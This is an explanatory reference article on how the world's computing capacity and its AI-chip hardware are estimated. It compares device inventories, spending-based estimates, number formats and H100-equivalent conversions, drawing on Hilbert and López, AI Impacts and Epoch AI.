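# Estimates of the world's computing capacity and the hardware available for AI

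## What is counted as computing capacity

Computing capacity is the total speed at which a group of machines can calculate, usually stated in operations per second. Researchers who forecast AI progress particularly want to know how much capacity AI could use, now and a few years from now. Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so this capacity limits how large the next models can be and how many people can run them.

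Estimates of the world's total computing capacity have often been missing or out of date. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, said in 2016 that it knew of no recent, plausible estimate, and it has since marked its own, *Global computing capacity*, as out of date. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, still wrote in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that public data on the total can be "fragmented and incomplete".

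"Global computing power" can mean at least three totals. The broadest includes every computer, even phones, games consoles and the processors inside other equipment. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López produced the best-known estimate of this total, about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second for 2007.

A narrower estimate counts only graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once and were first designed to draw images. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) gives about 4 × 10^21 operations per second for all the GPUs then working, with a range of 1.4 to 7.7 × 10^21. That figure probably includes the graphics circuits in Apple's devices, which people did not buy for AI.

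The narrowest count covers AI chips, meaning data-centre processors that companies build or sell mainly for AI. Epoch AI includes the flagship chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon but leaves out Nvidia's gaming GPUs and self-driving car chips.

For most forecasts, the relevant total is the computing capacity of AI chips alone. A large training run splits its work among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can exchange data with nearby chips at up to 900 gigabytes per second, far faster than phones can over home connections. The boundary between AI chips and other hardware is not exact, since some AI practitioners use gaming GPUs.

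### Instructions and operations

Older totals count instructions, which are single commands in a processor's own language, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another part of the program. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a movable decimal point. The usual unit for supercomputers and GPUs is FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second. Instructions and FLOPs measure different work. Much of an office computer's work is fetching, comparing and jumping, which adds instructions but no FLOPs. On an AI chip, one instruction can trigger hundreds of multiplications.

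To combine machines rated in different units into one total, Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, used millions of instructions per second (MIPS), as measured by a test program called Dhrystone 1.1, and converted the FLOP/s ratings of supercomputers and GPUs into MIPS. They chose MIPS because statistics in that unit were plentiful for the 1980s and 1990s. They do not claim that MIPS, which favours some computer designs over others, is theoretically better. AI Impacts converted in the other direction, treating instructions per second as similar to FLOP/s. Either method is accurate enough to estimate a total to the nearest power of ten, but not to support a claim that capacity grew by 30% in a year.

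A count of FLOPs depends on the convention used. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, publishes two figures for its speed. The project's *What conversion did you use for GPU to x86 FLOPS?* explains that the GPU convention counts a square root or an exponential as one operation, while the convention for ordinary processors counts them as 15 and 20. Such functions make up perhaps a tenth of the instructions, so the two totals differ by about a factor of two. The choice of convention matters less for AI chips, because nearly all their work is multiplying and adding. The number of bits used to represent each number matters far more for them.

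### Number formats

A chip stores each number in a fixed count of bits. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, which sets the number's size, and the rest hold its digits. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven, a 16-bit number two or three, and an 8-bit number barely one. The H100 has two 8-bit floating-point formats (Nvidia 2022). One uses four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, while the other uses five and two, which gives it a wider range but less precision. Many physical simulations need the long formats, but neural networks work well with short ones. The H100 can switch between 8 and 16 bits from one layer of a network to the next.

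Halving the width of each number in bits roughly doubles the peak speed listed on a chip's specification sheet. Each number takes half the storage and half the wiring, so twice as many can reach the arithmetic circuits in each clock cycle. A circuit wide enough for one 16-bit multiplication also has room for two 8-bit ones. XPU.pub, a site that analyses chip designs, infers that Google used such circuits in the seventh generation of its AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

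The rule has exceptions, as the H100's peak speeds show. The table draws on a compilation by Lockwood, and its last column gives the total for 20 million H100s. "Tensor cores" are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once.

| Format | One H100 (trillion operations per second) | 20 million H100s (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, ordinary circuits | 33.5 | 6.7 × 10^20 |
| 64-bit, tensor cores | 66.9 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
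| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 66.9 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format), tensor cores | 494.7 | 9.9 × 10^21 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 989.4 | 2.0 × 10^22 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,978.9 | 4.0 × 10^22 |

From TF32 downwards, each step to a shorter format doubles the speed. But on the tensor cores, 16-bit arithmetic is almost 15 times as fast as 64-bit, for a fourfold cut in width, because Nvidia gave most of the chip's matrix circuits to the short formats.

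A total without its number format is therefore close to meaningless. The AI Impacts figure of about 4 × 10^21 for all GPUs in early 2023 is in 32-bit operations. Twenty million H100s have ten times that capacity in 8-bit operations, but a third of it in ordinary 32-bit operations. AI Impacts also added Google's TPUs, rated in a 16-bit format, to GPUs rated at 32 bits. This made little difference to the total, because the TPUs were less than 1% of it.

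Companies also mix number formats when they compare computers. In *Ironwood*, its announcement of its seventh-generation TPU, Google wrote that a full group of 9,216 chips, at 42.5 × 10^18 operations per second, had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's largest supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics (2025) pointed out in *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* that Google was comparing its chips' speed on 8-bit numbers with El Capitan's speed on 64-bit numbers.

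### The H100-equivalent

To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of one H100, and multiplies the result by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second)

Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the seventh-generation TPU. That is 2.33 times the H100's 1,979 trillion, so a million of these chips are about 2.3 million H100e. The A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, reaches 624 trillion with 8-bit whole numbers, so a million A100s are about 0.32 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a ratio of 2.53 for Nvidia's later GB200. It lists Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion operations per second, which is a ratio of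 0.66.

Epoch AI picked 8-bit numbers because it understands that the major AI companies now use them widely for training models and for running finished ones (inference). It picked the H100 because a familiar chip is easier to picture than a number with 22 zeros.

Two details of the definition can each change a result by a factor of two. The first is that speeds must be "dense", meaning that they don't assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros that a network holds in a fixed pattern. Nvidia's product page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, twice the number in the formula, because that figure assumes sparsity. The second is that the 8-bit numbers may be floating-point or whole. Google Cloud lists the same 459 trillion operations per second for Google's TPU v5p with 8-bit floating-point numbers as with 16-bit ones, but the chip runs twice as fast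 with 8-bit whole numbers, according to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*. A v5p is therefore worth 0.23 H100e when measured with floating-point numbers and 0.46 with whole numbers.

The unit's basis has also changed. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), Epoch AI's first conversion of company holdings, compared chips by 16-bit speed. The choice of basis makes little difference for most chips, because their speed rises in the same proportion as the width of the numbers falls. The A100 comes to 0.32 H100e and the seventh-generation TPU to 2.33 on either basis. Some analysts avoid the choice by multiplying operations per second by the width of the numbers in bits. An H100 then scores about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

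At the end of 2025 the world had somewhat more than 20 million H100e. That follows from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which puts the GB200s and closely related GB300s at 3.4 million chips and roughly 40% of all supply. At about 2.5 H100e each they amount to 8.6 million H100e, and the whole to about 21 million. Taking a round 20 million, the conversion is:

- 20 million × 1,979 trillion ≈ 4 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second
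- 20 million × 989 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^22 16-bit operations per second

The 16-bit figure is the right one to compare with studies that measure capacity in 16-bit FLOP/s, such as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If the trends in that study continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will reach 2 × 10^22 16-bit FLOP/s, nearly as much as the total capacity that existed at the end of 2025.

### Stock, flow and use

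Twenty million H100e is a stock, the capacity that exists at a given date, whereas a flow is the capacity that suppliers add over a period. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them, or 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chip shipments had risen about 65% in one quarter, but their computing power had doubled because the newer chips are faster, so counting chips alone would have missed much of the growth.

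The stock of AI chips is all past sales minus the chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI adds up sales since 2022 and does not subtract retirements, although AI chips probably last only three to six years. This omission has little effect because Epoch AI finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and at that pace the stock of three years ago equals only about 3% of today's. Even if every chip failed after three years, the total would shrink by no more than about 3%.

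Sold, installed and used capacity also differ. Epoch AI tries to count the chips that suppliers have delivered ready for installation, some of which are not yet in a working data centre. "Used" can refer to who runs the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies, so adding the cloud companies' holdings to the AI developers' capacity counts many chips twice. "Used" can also refer to how busy the chips are, which sales records do not measure.

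Busy chips also fall short of their peak speed. An H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it must perform about 590 operations per byte to sustain its peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Work that requires fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic circuits idle for part of the time, which is why memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does.

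A calculation can inadvertently mix peak and achieved speeds. AI Impacts checked its 2023 total against PaLM, a Google language model whose training took 2.56 × 10^24 operations over 64 days, and concluded that the training had used about 0.01% of the world's GPU and TPU capacity. But the operations were work the chips had actually done, while the capacity was probably a sum of peak speeds, as AI Impacts noted in December 2024. PaLM's training therefore probably occupied more than 0.01% of the world's hardware.

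Published growth rates come either as an annual factor or as a doubling time. If capacity multiplies by g each year, then after t months it has multiplied by g^(t/12). Setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time in months:

t = 12 ln 2 / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 12 ln 2 is about 8.32. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The logarithm of 2.5 is 0.916, so additions double about every nine months. The stock grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, which has a logarithm of 1.194, so it doubles about every seven months. At these rates, additions would grow about 6-fold over two years and the stock about 11-fold.

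## Device inventories and the last full count of the world's computers

A device inventory estimates computing capacity by multiplying the number of devices of each type by the speed of one device, then adding the results. Martin Hilbert, then at the University of Southern California, and Priscila López, of the Open University of Catalonia, made the most thorough inventory so far, for the years 1986 to 2007.

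*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) covered computing as part of a larger project that tracked 60 technologies, including books, vinyl records, televisions and hard disks. It drew on more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of which concerned computing.

### How the count worked

Hilbert and López sorted computers into general-purpose computers, whose users decide what they do, and application-specific computers, which do a fixed job inside another device. The general-purpose group has six families: personal computers (PCs), servers and mainframes, supercomputers, games consoles, mobile phones and handheld organisers, and pocket calculators. The application-specific group has three: signal processors, which convert between analog and digital signals in modems and cameras; microcontrollers, which run things like microwave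 ovens and cars; and GPUs. One device can contribute to both groups. For example, a phone's main processor counts as general-purpose and its signal processor as application-specific.

The inventory of general-purpose devices is complete, but the inventory of application-specific devices is only a sample. Hilbert and López remark that the application-specific category could in theory include even dice cups and roulette wheels, as analog generators of random numbers. They sampled three large families of these devices, which was enough to show that application-specific devices had more capacity than general-purpose ones.

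The calculation for a given year is:

capacity = sum over all device types and ages of (number in use × speed of one device)

Age matters because the machines in use at any time were bought over several years, and a PC bought in 2001 still runs at its 2001 speed in 2007. Hilbert (2014) counts 66 computing subtypes with different speeds in *How much of the global information and communication explosion*. The 2007 inventory, for example, includes 3.4 billion mobile phones with a combined capacity of 3.7 × 10^17 instructions per second, or about 110 million per phone.

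The statistics had many gaps. Hilbert and López filled missing years by interpolation, and where sources contradicted each other they looked for a reasonable middle value. Where they had no figures for individual countries, they used at least two international profiles, one for the rich countries of the OECD and one for everywhere else.

### The results

The totals below are in instructions per second. The application-specific column is the difference between the published totals.

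| Year | General-purpose | Application-specific (sample) | Both | General-purpose share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10^14 | 4.3 × 10^14 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 41% |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 20% |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 16% |
| 2007 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 3% |

In 2007, PCs had 66% of the world's general-purpose computing capacity, consoles 25%, phones and organisers 6%, servers and mainframes 3%, and supercomputers 0.3%. In 1986, pocket calculators had the largest share, at 41%.

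The application-specific group changed even more. Microcontrollers had 90% of its capacity in 1986, but by 2007 GPUs had 97%. GPUs therefore made up about 94% of the combined total of 2 × 10^20, so the best-known figure for all the world's computers is mostly an estimate of graphics hardware. GPUs only speed up tasks that apply the same operation to many pieces of data, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes, so they could do much less on other work.

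The combined total looks plausible when checked against hardware prices. Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, cites a 2007 hardware price of about half a cent per million instructions per second. At that price, the whole stock would have cost about $1 trillion, or 1.5% of that year's world output. This is only a rough check because it applies one price to both GPUs and ordinary processors.

### Why one paper gives 58% growth and the other 61%

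The abstract of the 2011 paper puts the growth of general-purpose computing at 58% a year, while the 2012 article gives 61%. The difference is population growth. In the full text of the 2011 paper, Hilbert and López explain that 58% is the growth in capacity per person, which the abstract leaves out. The 61% is the growth of the world total, and the 2011 paper's own totals give the same rate:

(6.4 × 10^18 ÷ 3.0 × 10^14)^(1/21) ≈ 1.607

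World population grew by about 1.4% a year over the period, so total growth of 60.7% a year is about 58% per person (1.607 ÷ 1.014 ≈ 1.58). The second publication revised some of the figures for 2007, but this can't explain the gap, because the unrevised totals already yield 61%.

Application-specific computing capacity grew 83% a year per person and 86% a year in total. The doubling times in the 2011 paper, 18 months for general-purpose and 14 months for application-specific computers, are also per person. The total growth rates, 61% for general-purpose and 86% for application-specific computing, are the right ones to compare with a world total such as the stock of AI chips, and AI Impacts (2016) uses them.

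The 2011 paper also reports that growth peaked at 88% in 1998, a figure calculated in a third way. Hilbert and López divided each year's capacity by the total capacity of all earlier years back to 1977. If growth is steady over a long period, this ratio equals the ordinary growth rate. When growth speeds up or slows down, as it did around 1998, the two differ.

Hilbert later separated the growth in computing capacity into increases in the number of devices and in their speed. The two multiply, so 8% more devices and 49% more speed give 61% more capacity.

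| Annual growth | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 | 1986–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose: number of devices | 8% | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| General-purpose: speed per device | 36% | 70% | 42% | 49% |
| General-purpose: capacity | 47% | 82% | 56% | 61% |
| Application-specific: number of devices | 16% | 15% | 11% | 14% |
| Application-specific: speed per device | 47% | 63% | 81% | 63% |
| Application-specific: capacity | 70% | 87% | 101% | 86% |

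Faster devices contributed far more to growth than additional devices did in every period. The table also shows that growth in general-purpose computing slowed after 2000, while growth in application-specific computing sped up, mainly because of GPUs.

### How the authors' choices affect the total

Hilbert and López measured installed capacity, or what the machines could do if all of them ran all the time. They made a second estimate for general-purpose computers, weighted by the hours people used each type of machine. This came to 6–9% of installed capacity, or about 0.4 to 0.6 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. The weighted estimate still overstates the work done, because a processor is rarely fully busy while someone types.

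Weighting by use also changes each device type's share of total capacity. For 2007, the share of servers and mainframes rises from 3% to 11%, and that of supercomputers from 0.3% to 4%. The change is larger for 1986, when pocket calculators had the largest share of installed capacity but mostly sat unused, and servers and mainframes had 89% of the capacity in use.

Assumptions about how long devices last matter much less because, as with AI chips, most of a fast-growing stock is recent. If installed speed grows by 61% a year, purchases from the last three years make up 76% of the total ever bought, and those from the last five years make up 91%. Assuming a life of five years instead of three would raise the general-purpose total by about a fifth, and going from five years to ten would add another 9%. For application-specific computers, whose installed speed grows by 86% a year, going from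 three years to five would add only 13%.

The measure of performance has a much larger effect on the combined total, because the speed of GPUs had to be converted from FLOP/s into instructions per second. The true combined total for 2007 was about 1.0 × 10^20 instructions per second if the conversion made GPUs look twice as fast as they were, and about 3.8 × 10^20 if it made them look half as fast. The same error for supercomputers would have had almost no effect. The general-purpose total is less sensitive to conversion errors because most of it comes from PCs, which needed no such conversion.

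Hilbert and López considered using SPEC, a set of benchmark programs common in the computer industry, but its makers update it every few years, so its scores are not comparable over time. They also left out improvements in software. A better algorithm can finish a task with fewer instructions, so a machine of a given speed could do more in 2007 than in 1986. Correcting for this would have required statistics on which algorithms each kind of computer runs and how often, and none existed. Hilbert and López consider their computing estimates less solid than those for storage and communication, partly because no accepted theory defines a computer's performance.

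### Later counts

The series for computing stops at 2007. Hilbert's *Information & Communication Quantity* lists updates to 2014 for storage and communication but none for computing. Anyone who wants a later figure must extrapolate, as Naik (2014) did in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or count again with fewer data.

*Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, a 2023 article in the newsletter The Chip Letter, leaves out consumer devices and private data centres because its author wanted to know how much that year's new AI chips would add to the capacity that people could readily use. For the public cloud, the author assumed 30 million servers, a number the article calls a wild guess, each performing 500 billion 64-bit operations per second, for a total of 15 × 10^18. Older GPUs added at most 10 × 10^18, and the 500 fastest supercomputers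 added 5.2 × 10^18.

These add up to about 3 × 10^19, less than a sixth of the combined total that Hilbert and López found for 2007. The newsletter's total is lower because it leaves out most of the devices that dominated the earlier one and measures the rest in a number format that few GPUs are built for, not because the world's capacity shrank over those sixteen years.

Even this narrow total is doubtful because the number of servers is so uncertain. *Hybrid Serverless Computing* (2022) estimates that public clouds contain 10 to 100 million servers. At the newsletter's speed per server, they would perform 5 to 50 × 10^18 operations per second. The same paper estimates that there are 1 to 3 billion PCs and 6 to 7 billion smartphones, so its count of phones is much less uncertain than its count of cloud servers.

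The newsletter's comparison with new chips also depends on the number format. It estimates that 550,000 new H100s would add 14 × 10^18 operations per second at 64 bits, about half of what the public cloud already had. With the H100's tensor cores and a shorter format, the new chips would add about 400 × 10^18, against less than 50 × 10^18 for the existing stock. That eightfold advantage is probably too large, because it assumes 756 trillion operations per second per chip, and the fastest H100 reaches 495 trillion in TF32 without sparsity.

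A count from the BCG Henderson Institute, the Boston Consulting Group's research arm, covers a much longer period. In *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power*, Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024) estimate that the world's computing supply has grown by about 60% a year since the 1970s. They calculated supply for only two years, 1971 and 2023, by multiplying the number of devices by their average speed. The 1971 figure covers mainframes and minicomputers, and the 2023 figure covers PCs, mobile devices and servers.

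Growth of 60% a year for 52 years multiplies capacity by about 40 billion. A tenfold error at either end would move the annual rate only to about 53% or 67%, so the rate is fairly reliable, and it is close to the 61% that Hilbert and López found for general-purpose computers. But two end points cannot show when growth sped up or slowed down. The report gives no table of device numbers and speeds, mixes FLOPs with instructions, and does not list GPUs or consoles among its device types. It therefore offers a plausible long-run average for ordinary computers, but no total for 2023 that others could check.

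Some researchers count a single class of device. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall* (2025) multiplies each major brand's smartphone shipments in a year by the average speed of its processors, because its authors found no comprehensive statistics. The result for any one year covers only new phones, not phones already in use or other kinds of computer.

### What an inventory is good for

An inventory is especially useful for showing which machines hold the capacity. Without one, few people would have guessed that game consoles had eight times the capacity of all servers and mainframes in 2007, or that graphics hardware had overtaken microcontrollers in the 1990s.

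Long-term growth rates are also more reliable than the totals behind them. A method that overstates every year's total by the same factor still gives the right growth rate. Even if Hilbert and López's 2007 figure alone were wrong by a factor of two, their 61% annual growth rate would change by only about five percentage points.

Repeating the count would take a lot of work. The statistical appendix is 302 pages long, and much of the material came from equipment makers and private research firms. Such firms do not always reveal their methods. Hilbert and López, for example, could not fully explain why their estimate of digital storage differed from one by the market research firm IDC, because IDC's assumptions and sources were proprietary. A new inventory would also need new categories, because the 2007 count treats GPUs as parts with a fixed job. That description no longer fits the chips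 that companies buy by the hundred thousand to train and run AI models.

Hilbert and López describe an alternative method based on spending. James Short, Roger Bohn and Chaitanya Baru multiplied the amount companies had spent on servers by the performance that a dollar bought. This method doesn't require a count of machines, but it does require knowing what kind of hardware the companies bought.

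## Estimates from hardware spending

A spending estimate replaces the count of machines with a sum of money:

capacity = sum over recent years of (money spent × speed per dollar × share still working)

One can also reverse the calculation to check a claimed capacity, by working out what the hardware would have cost and whether the world could have spent that much. In 2016, AI Impacts used this check to reject an older estimate, then made its own estimate from spending.

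### Naik's extrapolation and its cost

Naik guessed in February 2014 that the world's computers could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s if they all ran at full capacity. He estimated that they actually performed about a hundredth of that, 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP/s. *The world’s distribution of computation (initial findings)*, a summary by MIRI, which commissioned his notes, describes the research as a "quick and dirty" starting point for others.

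Naik does not show his calculation, but extrapolating from the 2007 inventory gives figures close to the two ends of his range for work done. At 61% a year, the general-purpose total of 6.4 × 10^18 would have reached about 1.4 × 10^20 after six and a half years. At 86% a year, the application-specific total of 1.9 × 10^20 would have reached about 1.1 × 10^22. Hilbert and López were counting what the machines could do at full speed, while Naik's notes describe their general-purpose total as computations that computers actually carried out. He probably multiplied by a hundred to allow for idle machines, although the count already assumed that every machine was running. If so, nothing supports the top of his range for full capacity, and the trend supports only the bottom, about 10^22 FLOP/s.

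AI Impacts objected that the world could not have afforded even the bottom of the range. The cheapest hardware it knew of, GPUs, cost about $3 per GFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s) in April 2015, and it assumed that hardware lasts three years:

- 10^22 FLOP/s is 10^13 GFLOP/s, which costs $30 trillion at $3 each.
- Spread over three years, that is $10 trillion a year.
- World output was about $80 trillion a year, so computing hardware would have taken 13% of it.

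At the top of the range, the share is 1,300%. Grace (2016) compared the value of the hardware with the world's wealth instead, after tripling Naik's range to allow for two more years of growth. This made the hardware worth $10^14 to $10^16. The world's total wealth was about $2.5 × 10^14, so computers would have made up between 40% and 4,000% of it.

Assuming longer-lasting hardware does not solve the problem, because Naik's stock was supposedly growing by about 86% a year. Even if no machine ever failed, buyers would have acquired 46% of the stock in the latest year. That would be $14 trillion of hardware, or 17% of world output, more than the 13% that AI Impacts calculated. Lifetime does matter a lot for a fixed set of machines. In Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, the annual cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it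 lasts seven.

The objection to Naik's lower figure depends heavily on whether $3 per GFLOP/s was the right price. At 30 cents, 10^22 FLOP/s would have cost only 1.3% of world output a year. Grace thought it unlikely that large projects had found much cheaper hardware, because the price data already included supercomputers. Titan, a supercomputer built from GPUs and ordinary processors, did not seem to cost less per computation than its parts.

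### AI Impacts' estimate for 2015

To make its own estimate, AI Impacts needed the world's annual spending on hardware, and the published figures disagreed. Statista, a data company, gave $418 billion for 2012 in one place and $987 billion for 2013 in another, and AI Impacts could not explain the jump. It settled on a range of $300 billion to $1,500 billion for 2015. The rest of the calculation has four steps:

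1. At $3 per GFLOP/s, that money bought 1 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 2015.
2. With a three-year life and equal purchases each year, the stock was three times as large, or 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.
3. AI Impacts thought the truth was probably lower, by less than a factor of four, because earlier purchases were smaller and not all hardware was the cheapest available. This took the bottom of the range down to 7.5 × 10^19.
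4. The 2007 inventory had already found about 2 × 10^20, and the world's hardware had presumably not shrunk, so AI Impacts raised the bottom to that figure.

The result was 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the end of 2015. The lower bound is the 2007 total, so the spending data support only the upper bound. At $1 per GFLOP/s per year, the range corresponds to 0.3% to 1.9% of world output, which AI Impacts found much more plausible than 13%.

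The new range implies that capacity grew by a factor of between 1 and 7.5 after 2007. AI Impacts spread this over nine years and got growth of 0% to 25% a year. (Over the eight years from the end of 2007 to the end of 2015, the upper figure is 29%.) Hilbert and López had found growth of 61% and 86% a year for the two groups of computers up to 2007. AI Impacts was surprised by such a large change in a long-run trend and suggested that either hardware prices had stopped falling so fast or people had cut their spending.

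Much of the slowdown follows from the prices that AI Impacts chose. Grace checked the 2007 total using a price of half a cent per million instructions per second, or $5 per billion. AI Impacts treats instructions and FLOPs as equivalent, so the price fell only from $5 to $3 in eight years. A trillion dollars bought 2 × 10^20 operations per second at the first price and 3.3 × 10^20 at the second. Capacity could have kept growing at 61% a year only if spending had risen very rapidly. The comparison is loose because the first price covers computers in general and the second covers GPUs, but it shows that an error in either price would distort the estimated growth rate.

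AI Impacts now marks the page as out of date and refers readers to its 2023 estimate. It warns that the contents may have been wrong even for 2015, given new information that it has not yet incorporated and does not identify. AI Impacts first published the page on 16 February 2016 and last updated it on 17 April 2020.

### Why faster growth means a smaller stock

In an extrapolation like Naik's, faster growth gives a larger total. In a spending estimate it gives a smaller one, because the starting point is the latest year's purchases. If buyers acquired a capacity F this year, and purchases multiply by g each year, they acquired F/g last year and F/g² the year before. With a three-year life, the stock is:

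stock = F × (1 + 1/g + 1/g²)

The two earlier years add less when purchases grow faster. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the 1 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s that AI Impacts calculated for 2015.

| Growth in purchases per year | Stock ÷ latest year's purchases | Stock at the end of 2015 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 3.0 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 |
| 25% | 2.44 | 2.4 × 10^20 to 1.2 × 10^21 |
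| 61% | 2.01 | 2.0 × 10^20 to 1.0 × 10^21 |
| 86% | 1.83 | 1.8 × 10^20 to 9.1 × 10^20 |
| 150% | 1.56 | 1.6 × 10^20 to 7.8 × 10^20 |

Growth here means growth in the computing speed bought each year, which can rise even when spending stays constant if prices fall. However fast the growth, the stock is at least as large as the latest year's purchases, so this correction cannot exceed a factor of three.

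### The 2023 estimate

In April 2023 AI Impacts applied the method to graphics hardware alone and let each input vary from year to year. It took the size of the GPU market from consulting firms' figures for 2017 to 2022, and speed per dollar from price trends that Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu had fitted to a large set of GPUs. It estimated Google's TPUs separately, from the number of Google data centres that offered them.

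| Input or result | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU market before 2017 | Exponential growth | Slow growth | No change from 2010 |
| GPU market in 2023 | Same as 2022 | Continued fast growth | Exponential growth |
| Speed per dollar | Trend for machine-learning GPUs | Trend for all GPUs | Trend for the best-value GPUs |
| Average GPU life | 3 years | 6 years | All GPUs since 2010 still work |
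| All GPUs (32-bit FLOP/s) | 1.40 × 10^21 | 3.95 × 10^21 | 7.71 × 10^21 |
| All TPUs (16-bit FLOP/s) | 0.9 × 10^19 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^19 |
| Total (FLOP/s) | 1.41 × 10^21 | 3.98 × 10^21 | 7.77 × 10^21 |

AI Impacts calls its lifetime estimates highly speculative. Its best guess is based on anecdotes that GPUs last five years under heavy use and seven or more under moderate use. Its low estimate draws on a study of Titan that suggested GPUs last about three years in data centres.

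AI Impacts calculated the low total by setting every input low and the high total by setting every input high, so the range is not a 90% interval. If the errors are independent, such combinations are unlikely, and the range is too wide for the uncertainties it covers. But it leaves out an uncertainty that could be just as large. The market reports are behind paywalls, so AI Impacts could not see how the firms measured the market or exactly which products they included.

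AI Impacts' best guess for the combined capacity of all existing TPUs looks too low, though the error has little effect on the total. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 185,000 fourth-generation TPUs for the six months to March 2023 alone. At 275 trillion operations per second each, those chips provide 5.1 × 10^19 operations per second, well above AI Impacts' figure.

The 2023 estimate also points to slow growth. Its best guess is about 21 times the 1.8 × 10^20 of capacity that GPUs supplied in the 2007 inventory, which means growth of 22% a year over fifteen and a quarter years, with a range of 14% to 28%. Even if the 2007 figure was twice the true one, the best guess gives only 28%. Like the 2016 estimate, which used different prices and lifetimes, this implies that either growth in total graphics capacity slowed sharply after 2007 or one of the two totals is wrong by far more than a factor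 of two.

### Why AI chips come to a tenth as much

The chips that companies bought for AI made up a small part of this hardware. Adding every row of Epoch AI's table from the first quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023 gives 399,421 H100e. The sum is this reference's own, since Epoch AI does not publish a total for those five quarters:

| Chips | H100e sold, January 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|
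| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 258,106 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 | 102,531 |
| Google TPUs (from October 2022) | 38,784 |
| Total | 399,421 |

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which brings the total to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, a tenth of AI Impacts' best guess for the same date.

Most of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. AI Impacts counts every kind of GPU, while the Epoch AI table lists only AI chips. The table also starts in 2022 and omits Google chips before October of that year and other makers' chips before 2024. Epoch AI thinks those other makers supplied less than 10% of AI chips at the start of 2024 and an even smaller share before that, so their absence cannot explain a tenfold gap. Chips from before 2022 are a larger omission, but their combined computing power was far below that of the world's consumer graphics hardware.

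The gap between the two estimates is larger than it looks because they use different number formats. AI Impacts counts 32-bit operations on GPUs, while the figure of 4 × 10^20 is for 16-bit operations. An H100 is about 15 times slower in 32-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. If the other AI chips slow down by a similar factor, the 399,421 H100e amount to less than 3 × 10^19 32-bit FLOP/s, and all graphics hardware had well over 100 times their capacity in that format. The two estimates are compatible, but using the 2023 total as the capacity available for training large models would have overstated that capacity by at least a factor of ten.

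### The method applied to 2026

Goldman Sachs projects $1.019 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026 (Financial Express, 2026). Its economists started with the capital spending of the large US cloud companies and subtracted its 2022 level, because they think nearly all the increase since then has gone into AI. They then added spending by private AI companies and other firms exposed to AI around the world. They left out financial leases where they could, to avoid double counting hardware that two companies might both report. Two other methods, one based on company profits and forecasts and one on official investment and trade data, also gave about $1 trillion.

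Only part of this money buys chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that GPUs make up 39% of the cost of an AI data centre and networking 13%. Power, cooling and other mechanical and electrical systems account for almost a third.

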